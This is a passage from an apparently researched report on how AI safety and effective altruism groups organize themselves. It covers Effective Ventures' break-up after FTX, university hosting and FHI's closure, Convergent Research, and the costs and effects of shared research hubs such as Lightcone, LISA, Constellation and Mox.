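In late 2023 the boards decided to spin out every project and take on no new ones, partly because most of the projects wanted to leave. The boards also hoped to stop one project's legal or financial trouble from reaching the others, and to give each project a board with time to supervise it. Robinson adds that a charity with a lot of money and many activities attracts lawsuits, because more people have a reason to sue and they could win more.

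Effective Ventures expected this to take one to two years. Most of the larger projects met that timetable, based on the dates reported by Giving What We Can and in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

| Project | Left the umbrella |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | August 31, 2024 |
| GovAI | November 15, 2024 |
| Forethought | February 28, 2025 |
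| 80,000 Hours | March 31, 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers | April 11, 2025 |
| CEA, merged with the grantmaker EA Funds | Still inside in early 2026 |

CEA and EA Funds planned to leave the umbrella together on July 1, 2025, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar. They merged that day but stayed inside it. In early 2026, *Building sustainable momentum*, by Zach and Oscar, moved CEA's planned departure to early or mid-2026. The trustees of the British charity signed its accounts in January 2026 and expected it to wind down "in 2026 or beyond". Its entry at Companies House shows no dissolution.

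The accounts are also a rare record of what a large umbrella costs to run. In the year to June 2025, the British charity spent £4.4 million on support costs such as central salaries, rent and professional fees. That was 29% of its spending excluding grants to others and a write-down on a building, or 15% with the grants included. Without rent, repairs and a loss on disposing of assets, the 29% falls to about 21%. The dedicated sponsors in the previous section charge between 5% and 14% for a narrower service. Effective Ventures was expensive to run despite its size, although it was also paying for reforms and its own closure.

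Support costs fell by 29% from the previous year, while the projects' direct spending fell by 36%. When teams leave an umbrella, the remaining ones have to pay for an audit, a legal team and leases that once served a larger group, so the last project to leave can face a high bill.

Projects that leave an umbrella also take on new overhead. CEA's operations team grew from five people to 16 during 2025, partly by taking on nine of the umbrella's operations staff. CEA now runs its own finance, legal, recruitment and property work. 80,000 Hours (2025) set up two British entities, a nonprofit for its operations and a charity that receives donations, each with a board. Giving What We Can created one charity in the United States and another in Britain. These two projects used to share two charities and now run four entities between them. Robinson doesn't think the break-up will significantly reduce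 the projects' impact, but he accepts that the smaller ones will find it hard to run their own operations.

The new organizations are not fully independent of each other either. 80000_Hours' *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists directors including CEA's chief operating officer, who had sat on an Effective Ventures board, and an employee of Coefficient Giving. A lawsuit against CEA can no longer take 80,000 Hours' money, but both organizations would still suffer if Coefficient Giving lost interest in this kind of work.

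The accounts show that a host can meet its reserves policy while having little money it can spend freely. At the end of June 2025, the British charity's current assets exceeded its short-term debts by £11.7 million, which it described as about a year of operating costs and well above its six-month minimum. But donors had restricted almost all of that to particular purposes. The charity's free reserves were £62,563, enough for about five days of support costs. A year earlier, they had been -£1.3 million.

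The charity bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, in April 2022 as a venue for events. The abbey's main funders later decided that it wasn't worth supporting, and the charity wrote £8.6 million off the building's value. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that £17 million from Coefficient Giving, none of it in cryptocurrency, paid for the purchase. The headline still called the owner "crypto-backed" more than three years after FTX failed, which shows how long a reputation can last. The loss did not come out of the other projects' restricted funds, but the charity spent more than £250,000 of central money on the house's running costs in a single year.

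### Bad management or a bad form?

Several of these failures would have hurt any charity. A stand-alone organization can also grow for years without a chief executive, ignore its financial policies and spend a grant before it arrives. Organizations outside the umbrella had also taken FTX money and had to worry about repaying it. Better management would have made the crisis shorter and less expensive. Robinson points out, for instance, that lawyers charge much more to write policies in a hurry than to write the same policies in a quiet year.

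These problems came from the umbrella structure itself, and better management would not have fixed them. The projects shared legal risk, the same rule on public statements could not suit both a podcast and a grantmaker, and the board had to divide its time between a dozen projects. Robinson reports that board members put in more hours than is usual at a charity, but fewer hours per project than an ordinary charity's board would. The problems would be much smaller at an umbrella with three similar teams than at one with twelve different ones.

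The two-country structure belongs somewhere in between. Two boards and, later, two chief executives had to agree on each important decision, and their lawyers had to work out which conversations were confidential under both American and British law. Robinson suspects somebody could design a host without parallel boards, but a charity that employs people and raises money in both countries will still need an entity in each, or an employer of record.

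He blames part of the friction on Effective Ventures never telling joining projects how cautious it intended to be. Cautious and bold projects ended up under the same host, and the rules that followed the collapse seemed arbitrary to both. A host could avoid much of this by publishing its limits on risk before it admits any projects.

He also thinks the organization undervalued professional experience and should have hired people with backgrounds in finance and law much earlier. This diagnosis is more doubtful, although the Charity Commission's findings support him on finance. One commenter who had wanted more outside experts listed all the major problems at Effective Ventures that they knew of and checked whether such experts had helped. The experts had done better in some cases, and insiders in about as many others. A second person who tried this got a similarly mixed result. Neither published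 the list, and experts who arrive during a crisis may do worse than experts who built the system.

Robinson still believes fiscal sponsors have a role. Even during the crisis, some project leaders told him that joining had been right for them, and outside groups kept asking to join. He thinks someone should start a new sponsor instead of repairing this one, because of its history and awkward structure. He ran the American charity and now runs CEA, so he has reasons to defend both the reforms and the break-up. But he is frank about specific errors, and much of his account matches the regulator's.

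Umbrellas can also end without a scandal, and one that does its job well may produce teams that no longer need it. Daughters of Charity of St Vincent de Paul Services, created in 2012 to unite six British poverty charities, dissolved its group structure in March 2026. Civil Society's *Poverty relief charity to close after group structure dissolved* (2026) quotes its explanation that the members had developed "strong governance" and "independent leadership" and could manage alone. The members were already separate charities, which should have made the separation easier. Effective Ventures similarly explained its own break-up by saying that many of its projects were by then well established.

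### Caution and silence

In 2023 Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, argued that housing several large, established organizations in one legal body makes them too timid and too secretive. She did not object to sponsorship in general, and had used it for a short project of her own.

She argues that a project that publishes something controversial may gain most of the benefit, but any lawsuit affects every project under the same host. The host therefore has reason to refuse risks that would be sensible for the project to take on its own. This particularly discourages openness, because its benefits are vague and spread across the public, while the legal danger is specific.

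She adds that asking takes time, even when everybody would accept the risk. The project still has to check with them, and busy people may take weeks to answer a question none of them feels strongly about. Some projects will give up before they get an answer, and nobody will record that as a refusal.

Van Nostrand's main example is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because the story is anonymous and nobody can check it. The leader of an Effective Ventures project wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue, and someone at the umbrella said no. When Van Nostrand checked the story with the leader, they told her that the comments might have been too angry and that Effective Ventures might have agreed if pressed. She offered to let the leader tell the story under their own name, but they felt they would have to consult colleagues first, so she dropped the idea. She took that difficulty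 as further evidence for her view.

Robinson had been in charge, and his account, published the following year, is better evidence. He makes nearly the same argument as she does. He writes that speaking about FTX mattered to only some projects, while the legal risk fell on all of them, and that this was one reason he was glad to see the projects separate. But he thinks that people with their own lawyers would probably have received the same advice to keep quiet. The umbrella's clearest added burden was therefore on people at projects with little connection to FTX.

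A smaller point she raised is that people who deal with hosted projects get used to being paid by organizations they have never heard of. Her first payment from FTX's grant programme came through CEA, and her second came from a company called North Dimensions. She put this down to sloppy administration and didn't ask. She later learned that FTX had bought the company for its bank account, which it seems to have used improperly. An honest sponsor doesn't cause fraud by having a different name from its projects, but fraud is easier to hide when people are used to not asking who is paying them.

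Gooen, whose research group is a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, replied that a sponsor can also prevent bad behavior. He expected that if his group handled money badly, Rethink Priorities would object or remove it. He also thought Van Nostrand's complaint applied to any large company, since divisions often want to do profitable things that would damage the parent's brand. Van Nostrand answered that such benefits come from active management, which a shared legal entity doesn't guarantee. She also doubted the comparison with companies, because few department heads want to put their employer at risk for the public good.

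In a separate discussion, another commenter suggested a compromise in which a project would keep its own entity, board, money and intellectual property, and pay the umbrella to supply staff and do the work. Either side could end the arrangement, and the project could try to hire the staff directly. Someone from Rethink Priorities replied that this wouldn't serve the purpose of sponsorship, since the project would still need its own charitable status and books. The commenter agreed that it made little sense for a new project. For an established one with a $2 million budget, the right to leave might be worth the extra paperwork.

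Van Nostrand guessed that large organizations should not share a legal entity, but that sponsorship still makes sense for short projects and new ones. The boards of Effective Ventures reached much the same conclusion within months.

### Universities as hosts

Universities are the oldest umbrella institutions in research, and a good part of the AI safety field works inside them. A professor's research group has its own name and grants, but the university employs the staff, signs the contracts and owns the equipment. The group can use a payroll office, legal department, library and visa service that a small team could not afford alone. It can also supervise doctoral students, which it could not do under a fiscal sponsor.

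The university charges for this through indirect costs, a percentage added to a grant to pay for buildings and administration. In the United States, each large research university negotiates a rate with the federal government, often between 50% and 65%. The rate applies to the direct costs of the research, not to the whole grant. If a rate *r* applies to all the direct costs, the university's share of the grant is *r/(1 + r)*, which is 37.5% at a rate of 60%.

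For the $500,000 grant in the previous section, that would be $187,500 for the university and $312,500 for the research. Many private foundations cap overhead at 10% or 15% instead of paying the federal rate. At 10%, the university would receive about $45,500 and the group about $454,500. That is close to what the cheaper fiscal sponsors would leave the group, and the university usually provides a desk as well. But the university's costs don't fall when the funder pays less, so administrators may be slow to help with such a grant.

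The indirect cost rate usually doesn't apply to some spending, such as expensive equipment, student tuition and most of any large subcontract. At many universities, a $100,000 server would cost a grant $100,000, while $100,000 of rented cloud computing would cost it $160,000 at a 60% rate. A group might therefore buy the server even if renting would suit its research better.

In Britain, by contrast, the public research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full economic cost, including overheads, and the university covers the rest. Charities often pay only the direct costs, so a group funded mainly by donations can cost its university money even while bringing in millions.

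BERI, a charity that offers free help to university groups, exists largely because of university rules on hiring and spending. Suppose a group needs to hire a programmer for three months, for a total of $20,000. The university might have to advertise the post, approve a contract and add $12,000 in indirect costs. If a funder has given BERI money for that group, the group's leader can ask BERI to hire the programmer instead. BERI checks that the work fits its charitable purpose, signs the contract and pays the invoice with money that never enters the university's accounts.

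Buying items such as laptops and flights through BERI saves time as well as overhead, but BERI can't give a researcher an academic post, let them supervise students or keep a group open when the university wants to close it.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was among the first groups BERI set out to help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centers to study the risks of advanced AI. GovAI began at FHI, moved to Effective Ventures in 2021, and later became independent. It has therefore used three of the structures covered here.

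FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and money. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

FHI's final report, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, describes how faculty bureaucracy slowly stifled the institute. FHI had grown by moving fast on unusual projects that donors were willing to fund, and this fitted badly with the faculty's rules. One administrator invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that would be about 26 hours of work for the administrator and their colleagues.

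Sandberg also blames FHI itself for putting too little effort into university politics and faculty relations, and for sometimes badly misjudging how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford. As it grew, FHI also needed a more formal organization than the one that had worked for a few philosophers.

This is one side's account, and Oxford has said little in public about its reasons. A philosophy faculty that is responsible for an institute's contracts, finances and conduct might reasonably worry if the institute is growing quickly and dislikes the faculty's procedures. Few funders would have predicted the closure, since FHI had money, famous staff and the protection of an old and wealthy university. It closed because its host no longer wanted it, and donors could not change that by offering more money.

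Unlike at Effective Ventures, the danger at Oxford was to the team from its host. Oxford was so large that FHI's mistakes couldn't threaten its finances, and none of FHI's neighbors could have bankrupted FHI. But FHI mattered so little to Oxford's budget that it had hardly any power in a dispute. A group that leaves a university also can't simply take its grants, because the university holds them and the funder usually has to agree to a transfer.

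FHI shared Trajan House, an Oxford building, with Effective Ventures and the Global Priorities Institute, another research center at the university. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reports that both institutes have ceased operations. Effective Ventures is also closing.

### Convergent Research

Convergent Research, an American nonprofit started in 2021, creates focused research organizations. These are full-time teams that each pursue one technical goal for around five years, often with budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. Convergent decides roughly when each team will end before the team begins. The teams build things that are too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a startup. One maps the wiring of brains, another develops tools for growing unfamiliar microbes, and a third maintains Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can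 check.

Each team has its own leader, staff and public name. Convergent helps design and fund each team, and a central operations group helps with tasks such as legal set-up, finance and hiring. The scientists who lead the teams can therefore start their research without first learning how to run a charity.

The time limit avoids a problem that Effective Ventures had. 80,000 Hours stayed there for well over a decade, until it was a mature organization with very different needs from those of a new fellowship for teenagers. A team with a five-year plan has to decide early what will happen to its staff, data and tools. It might close, become a company or an independent charity, or pass its work to a university.

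A time limit would suit some AI safety work, such as building a set of tests or a shared software tool. It would suit a policy group less well, because the group's value depends on relationships with officials that take years to build. There is little evidence yet on how these endings turn out, since the first teams are only now reaching five years.

At least one of Convergent's teams, the Lean team, is instead a limited liability company (LLC). When a US charity is the only owner of an LLC, the IRS normally treats the LLC as part of the charity for tax purposes, so the LLC needs no tax exemption of its own. But the LLC signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. Someone who sues it can usually collect only from the LLC's assets, unless a court finds that the owner never really treated it as separate.

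If each Effective Ventures project in the United States had been a separate LLC, FTX's creditors could probably have pursued only the projects that received FTX money. The others might have felt free to speak and raise funds much sooner, though they would still have shared a parent organization, its board and some bad press. Each LLC also needs its own bank account, contracts and records, which costs money and restores some of the duplication that teams joined the umbrella to avoid.

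### Design features that differ

| | Effective Ventures in 2022 | Oxford and FHI | Convergent Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position of a team | Part of one or both charities | Part of a university faculty | Can be an LLC with its own debts |
| Planned end | None | None | Set near the start |
| Day-to-day control of the host | Unpaid boards | Faculty and university administrators | Full-time central staff |
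| Similarity of the teams | Low | Low | Different sciences, similar structure |
| Largest danger to a team | Another team's trouble | The host's decisions | Loss of the host's funders |

Convergent's design looks the safest of the three, but it is the newest and has never faced anything like the failure of FTX. Its teams are also far larger than a typical AI safety group. A five-person group with a budget of $900,000 a year would probably not want to keep separate contracts and accounts inside its host. It might instead accept the shared liability for two years and leave before the host had taken on enough other teams to make that liability dangerous.

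A larger team that expects to stay should negotiate over control. Effective Ventures could stop a project from speaking publicly, and Oxford could stop FHI from hiring, and neither team had a right to leave with its funds. An agreement could name the few subjects on which the host may block a public statement, set a deadline for the host's decision, and require the host to transfer the team's funds, data and name if either side ends the arrangement. A university will rarely sign such terms with a research group, but a charity that wants to attract good teams might.

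Funders can help build a host's reserves by giving unrestricted grants, which the teams can't do. A donor who restricts every gift to a particular project leaves the host with nothing to absorb a shock. At the British charity's 2025 level of spending, three months of support costs would have been £1.1 million, about 18 times its free reserves. An unrestricted grant of that size would have been less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving paid for Wytham Abbey.

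## Shared offices and research hubs

Unlike a project inside an umbrella organization, a team in a shared office isn't responsible for its neighbors' debts. It may save money on premises, and its neighbors may help by commenting on a draft or fixing a software problem over lunch. Any landlord who rents out small rooms can offer the saving. Research hubs also promise useful neighbors, but that benefit is much harder to check.

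### Renting a small piece of a large building

A five-person team has trouble finding an office mainly because landlords rent out space in large units. Mission Local (2024) reported the asking rents for furnished floors at Solaris, a shared technology campus in San Francisco that was about to close in December 2024. They were $8,500 a month for 5,000 square feet and $17,000 for 10,000, or $1.70 per square foot. Five people need perhaps 700 square feet, which would cost about $1,200 a month at that rate, but the smaller unit was seven times that size.

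Mox, a hub in the same city for AI safety and related work, charges $3,200 a month for a private four-person office and $800 for each additional person, so five people would pay $4,000. This is more than three times what their floor area would cost at the Solaris rate, but less than half the price of the smaller Solaris unit. The 5,000-square-foot Solaris unit would be cheaper only for a team of at least 11, which would also have to run the space itself. Mox's price covers monitors, internet, utilities and meeting rooms, and a tenant can leave with 30 days' notice. Five people's rent would be a little over 5% of the budget for the group with $900,000 a year.

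A shared office also has to cover the rent on empty desks. Solaris had 70 desks, and shortly before it closed, people were using between 30% and 70% of them, depending on the day. At the asking rent for all 20,000 square feet, each desk in use would cost $486 a month at full occupancy, $694 at 70% and $1,619 at 30%. Thomas Schulz, who announced the closure, blamed limited demand from young startups. Those that did pay soon moved to another city or a bigger office. An AI safety hub can lose tenants in the same way, since a successful team of five may soon grow to fifteen.

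Training programmes make occupancy even less steady because their participants arrive and leave together. Lightcone Infrastructure once furnished a second floor for a group of MATS researchers and hired someone to help run it, then had to give up the space when demand fell.

### What the Lightcone Offices cost

Lightcone ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023 and mostly didn't charge the people who used them. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a 2023 account by its leaders Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, gives monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year.

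Around 100 people had more or less permanent access to the offices, which cost about $1,160 a month per person, including $700 for rent and $350 for food. Keycard records don't count guests, who probably raised the number of visitors by 30% to 50%. If all 100 regulars came in a given week, guests would bring the total to 130 to 150 visitors, and the monthly cost would be $775 to $895 per visitor. The cost per visitor would be higher in weeks when some regulars stayed away.

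The food is easier to justify than the rent. If a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour, spending $350 a month on food pays for itself if it saves ten minutes each working day.

Habryka and Pace estimate that the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. They had started in a WeWork, which rents furnished offices on short terms, because they didn't know whether anyone wanted the space. The office was running within three weeks, and they could leave within two months, whereas an ordinary lease would have committed them for 12 to 24 months.

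Flexible space at 1.5 times the rent is cheaper than a lease only if the tenant leaves before two-thirds of the lease term has passed, which is 16 months for a 24-month lease. Lightcone stayed for about 19 months and paid around $1.33 million, while a two-year lease would have cost $1.12 million, even with the last five months unused. But Lightcone could not have known in 2021 how long it would stay, and the lease would have been far more expensive if the experiment had failed after six months. For a team with a one-year grant, the threshold is eight months.

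Ordinary Berkeley offices were cheaper still, with landlords asking $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot a month for unserviced space around 2023. Lightcone's two WeWork floors had cost about $7 per square foot, but that price included furniture and upkeep, so the real gap was smaller.

### Why Lightcone closed them

Habryka's main reason was that he had come to distrust the community he was supporting, and he mentioned money only as one of the things he could no longer justify putting into it. He had assumed that the people working on AI risk were broadly on the right track and that better infrastructure would help them do more good. The collapse of FTX strengthened doubts he already had. He also worried that much alignment research was helping AI companies build more capable systems, in which case an office that made everybody more productive could do harm.

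Pace had more practical complaints. He thought he had to spend at least a fifth of his week at an office, and ideally half, to run it well, while Lightcone was also developing another site. He found it hard to experiment with an office because people mostly wanted a desk and to be left alone. Many of the MATS researchers stayed for only about ten weeks. He would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and then supported a few for longer.

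He also thought the office had produced few new projects, except between people who already knew each other well. This is unusually frank for someone with good reason to praise the office, but it is still one person's impression. Before the office closed, he interviewed the leaders of the three organizations based there and 13 other people, and learned of benefits he hadn't noticed.

Lightcone has since opened Lighthaven, a venue in a former Berkeley hotel. Lighthaven mainly hosts events and programmes and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. It charges for most things, and Habryka now prefers to charge whenever possible because free space had encouraged people to flatter whoever controlled it.

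### Four hubs and who pays for them

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded and ran it, write that a limited number of visitors can come for free and long-term residents pay according to their circumstances. Researchers who can't pay may still ask for a place. Residents have 24-hour access to a desk, two meals a day and help with immigration. LISA also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship.

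By early 2025, LISA had five full-time staff and was looking for its first chief executive. It housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, several training programmes and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations. According to the Charity Commission's register entry under its legal name, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA registered as a charity on January 14, 2025. This was 16 months after it opened, and it had to go through the same paperwork as its tenants.

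Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been a large supporter of the London Initiative for Safe AI. It granted £1,268,000 in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*), and also gave £640,000 over two years for the office and £563,600 for general support. With a further $237,000, the total is about $3.4 million.

Constellation, a larger shared office in Berkeley, began as a project of Redwood Research and now belongs to its own charity. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, it received $3 million in June 2023 for an office where people from roughly 20 organizations worked. Another $3.2 million followed for general support, and two more grants totalling $16.75 million went to its programmes and their running costs, bringing the total to almost $23 million. Over 200 people from dozens of organizations attend each week, and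 hundreds more make shorter visits each year, according to Constellation's job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*.

Constellation does much more than rent out space, so dividing the grants by the number of desks would be misleading. It lists more than 30 staff, including an interim chief executive, an executive chef, event organizers and managers for several research fellowships. Its incubator gives founders office space, operational help, introductions and four months of funding. A new team could try out an idea there before paying for its own office or a full set of administrative services.

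FAR.AI, one of the three organizations based at the Lightcone Offices, opened FAR Labs nearby in March 2023, the month the offices closed. FAR Labs grew to about 30 members that year, mostly from four organizations, and a later job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, mentions over 40. According to its *Programs*, FAR.AI offers visitors up to four weeks free and sets longer-term prices to cover operating costs. QURI, Gooen's small research group, is a member, so it shares an office with FAR.AI, while sharing its administration with Rethink Priorities.

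Mox has published the most useful figures. Its fundraising appeal from early 2026, *Mox is the largest AI safety community space in San Francisco*, describes a four-floor, 40,000-square-foot building with room for over 300 desks, and reports 183 members, 15 private offices, five staff and 377 events in a year. Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000 from members, offices and visiting fellowships, so users covered about 77% of the cost. The gap was about $164 a month per member.

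Building costs were 35% to 40% of Mox's spending, or $1.14 to $1.30 per square foot. That is less than the Solaris asking rent, so Mox's building is evidently cheap. Staff cost about as much as the building, so a funder that looks only at rent would miss a large part of the cost of running a hub.

Mox hoped to break even by the end of 2026. It expected monthly revenue to grow by $10,000 to $15,000 each month for three to six months, and monthly costs to settle at about $160,000. Revenue would cover costs after four months at the faster rate, or six at the slower rate. If revenue grew at the slower rate for only three months, it would level off at $130,000 a month, and Mox would still need $360,000 a year from donors. Mox had raised $550,000 in 2025, about a third of the smallest annual budget it originally proposed, and had only a few months of cash left when it launched the appeal.

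| Hub | Scale | Who pays | How people get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, closed 2023 | About 100 regulars | Mostly donors | Lightcone staff chose members |
| LISA, London | Five staff in early 2025 | Residents at varying rates, donors | Application, expert review, references |
| Constellation, Berkeley | Over 200 people a week | Large grants | Staff evaluation, fellowships, incubator |
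| FAR Labs, Berkeley | Over 40 people | Free for four weeks, then members | Application |
| Mox, San Francisco | 183 members, 15 offices | Users 77%, donors 23% | Application, fit with its aims |

Mox lets staff of partner organizations come in twice a month for free, so a team that only needs to visit San Francisco occasionally may not have to pay for office space there. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting organization Metaculus, said his colleagues use Mox on visits to the city instead of renting desks elsewhere.

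### Does working nearby help research?

The best studies of this question come from other fields. They avoid the main problem with simply comparing people inside and outside a hub, which is that people who choose to work together may already have more in common.

Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Christian Catalini studied 251 startups at one of the largest technology co-working buildings in the United States. Startups were assigned offices at random, so they didn't choose their neighbors. The researchers tracked whether each startup adopted web technologies that a nearby startup already used. Close neighbors were more likely to copy each other, but startups more than 20 meters apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors.

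Social contact seemed to explain much of the effect. Neighbors were more likely to attend the same social events, and startups learned most from others that they socialized with but did not closely resemble. Picking up a web tool is very different from making a discovery in AI safety, but new teams often lack this sort of practical knowledge. Given the distance result, a tenant at one end of a four-floor hub may not benefit from an expert at the other, so the hub's managers should plan seating carefully and give people reasons to meet.

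Catalini (2018) studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced them over many years to move into whatever space was free. Some ended up beside laboratories they would never have chosen. Pairs that came to share a location became 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other.

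Catalini found that neighboring laboratories did not collaborate any less after they moved apart. If the main benefit of a hub is finding a collaborator, a researcher may therefore get much of it from a month at FAR Labs. Catalini also found that laboratories in the same place started more weak projects as well as more strong ones, perhaps because it was easy to try something with the people next door. The number of new collaborations is therefore a poor measure of a hub's success.

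In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they exchanged ideas. Two scientists in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two in different sessions.

The increase is large, but few pairs of scientists ever apply together, and an application is only the beginning of a project. A hub of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in 500 would start a project anyway, that is about ten projects, and a 75% increase would add seven or eight.

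A single evening made a difference even though these scientists already worked near each other at the same institution. A funder that mainly wants researchers to find collaborators could therefore pay for a series of well-planned meetings before paying for a building. A permanent office makes more sense for groups that need frequent help or need desks anyway.

Even a small benefit can justify the price of a shared office for a team. A researcher who costs $180,000 a year, including overhead, would cover the price of an $800-a-month desk by getting about 5% more done. But a noisy room or a long commute could easily reduce their output by that much. Roche, Catalini and Boudreau's studies make it likely that proximity creates some useful contact, but they don't show whether a five-person AI safety group would gain more than it loses.

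### Why the success stories don't settle it

There are many positive anecdotes about hubs. Fox and colleagues mention residents who went on to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Constellation reports that dozens of people from its programmes have moved into safety jobs at organisations like these. It also quotes Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, as saying that every lunch there leads to rich discussions. The founder of a fellowship for video creators thinks that moving into AI safety would have been three to five times as hard without Mox.

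Hubs choose people who are already likely to do well. LISA mainly admits residents with a record of good research or a convincing reference. Constellation's *Program Coordinator* describes a job that includes investigating which members to admit. The better a hub is at choosing members, the more impressive their careers will look, even if the office does nothing for them.

Suppose 60% of the people a hub accepts would get a safety job without it, and the hub raises this to 65%. If 30% of rejected applicants get such a job, the hub could report that its members are more than twice as likely as rejected applicants to get one. The hub would have caused only five percentage points of that 35-point difference.

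A hub could compare applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, or choose among borderline applicants by lottery. It would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, and all of these offices are far too small for that.

Interactions inside the building would be easier to study. A hub with 200 people has 19,900 possible pairs, so it could assign some desks at random and record who comments on whose drafts or writes papers together. This would test Pace's suspicion that people mostly work with those they already know, but it wouldn't show whether the research got better.

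Praise for shared offices and research hubs, like the testimonials for fiscal sponsors, comes mostly from people who stayed and still depend on the host. A hub could learn more by interviewing everyone who left in the past year.

### Groupthink and who gets to decide

Working together may help people share ideas, but it may also make their ideas too similar. Catalini found signs of this in Paris, where laboratories in the same place grew more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, while those that moved apart diverged. This could be a serious drawback in AI safety, where researchers don't yet know which approaches will work.

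Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment and thought they did better work after getting some distance from it, though he wasn't sure whether their work had improved. He also felt strong pressure to keep out interesting people who were a little awkward. He gave in to it, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

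According to Pace, the Lightcone Offices team invited people whose work it respected, as well as people and organizations in good standing in the community, which could mean having a large grant from a leading funder. It turned away people who had broken important norms or whom many others would find unpleasant to work with. Pace said good standing had dominated his choices in the last year. A newcomer with an unpopular idea and no funding would have had trouble meeting that criterion.

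LISA's founders recognize the danger and have a reasonable response. Fox and colleagues want to support many research agendas, so that one mistaken idea doesn't undermine all the work in the building, and they look for residents who are humble and curious. But they also select for "cultural fit", and their admissions advisers include leaders of the organizations already there. These advisers know the research well, but they may also be quicker to see the value of work that resembles their own.

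Mox deals with the problem by admitting a wider range of people. It doesn't follow one theory of AI safety, and its tenants have included an animal welfare group and a company building what it calls a preschool for robots. The co-working study suggests this variety could be useful if the tenants talk to each other. The variety also makes Mox harder to judge as an AI safety expense, because some of the subsidy goes to other work.

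A hub can still remove a team after it moves in. In its *Membership overview*, LISA reserves the right to withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion, including that of a single employee of a member organization. A hub needs a quick way to remove somebody who harasses others, but a tenant that could lose its office without a stated reason may hesitate to criticize its host or the host's friends. A team that depends on the office should ask for a written notice period before removal for any reason other than misconduct.

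### Confidential work in a shared building

A hub can suit sensitive work better than an ordinary co-working office. Fox and colleagues point out that researchers may not want strangers to overhear some conversations, and that no other London office at the time admitted only AI safety professionals.

Being overheard can be a problem even when the other people in a shared office work in AI safety. Mox's members include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Constellation's users come from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. A small group testing one company's unreleased model could be sitting next to an employee of a competitor.

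Mox offers lockable rooms and recommends them to organizations with intellectual property to protect. A team of four pays $800 per person for a room, the same price as individual desks in the shared area. Two people who take the same room pay $1,600 each. Organizations at LISA can also reserve private offices when there is space.

A locked room protects papers and screens, but staff can still reveal confidential information in conversation, and hubs expect many useful conversations to happen over lunch. A team under a confidentiality agreement should tell its staff what they may discuss outside the room. It should also check whether the agreement allows the work to be done in a shared building at all, since some projects will need an office of their own.

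### When the funder pays for the desks too

If Coefficient Giving changed its mind about an area of research, a team at LISA or Constellation could lose its grant at the same time as the hub lost the money that kept its desks cheap. A group with its own lease would lose only its grant, though it might be left with rent it couldn't pay.

Some of the funder's staff have also worked from Constellation, where they presumably learn a lot about which teams are doing well. A researcher in the building may be able to explain an idea to a grantmaker over coffee, while someone in another city has to send an application. Tenants may also be more careful about what they say around someone who could decide on their next grant. Funders can reduce the unequal access by meeting teams based elsewhere, but tenants' caution is harder to avoid while they share an office with funders.

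The hubs' leaders also overlap. OpenCharities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Ryan Kidd and Adam Gleave among LISA's trustees in 2026. Kidd is at MATS, which has run programmes in LISA's building, and Gleave leads FAR.AI and so oversees another hub. They know what researchers need from an office, and trustees can withdraw from decisions that affect their own organizations. But the overlap means a team that falls out with one hub may have to deal with some of the same people at another.

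LISA wanted its new chief executive to find more donors and sources of revenue. Mox and FAR Labs already rely more on charging their users, though many tenants pay their rent out of grants from the same few funders. Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, has paying customers, but Lightcone still thought it would need around $2 million in donations to keep all its projects going in 2026, and expected to close the venue and start selling it if it raised less than $1.4 million.

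A funder could give teams enough money for rent and let them choose between a hub, an ordinary office and working from home. Hubs would then have to compete for tenants, and an empty one would close sooner. This wouldn't work for researchers who don't have a grant yet, or for free public events, so the funder might still pay a hub directly for those. Covering Mox's whole deficit, at its early 2026 level, would cost about $2,000 a year per member, less than three months' rent for one desk.

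## Shared hiring and bought-in operations

A team can rent desks in a research hub and still do all its own hiring, bookkeeping and payroll. Or it can buy help with this work while remaining a separate legal entity that holds its own funds.

### What it costs to hire one person

Small AI safety organizations rarely publish the hours they spend on hiring, but Mieux Donner, a French charity that promotes effective giving, has published its own. *From job posting to hire* (2026) reports that a team of about two people received 424 applications and hired three. The team spent about 20 hours designing the process, 40 on outreach and 100 reviewing candidates, or about 53 hours per hire.

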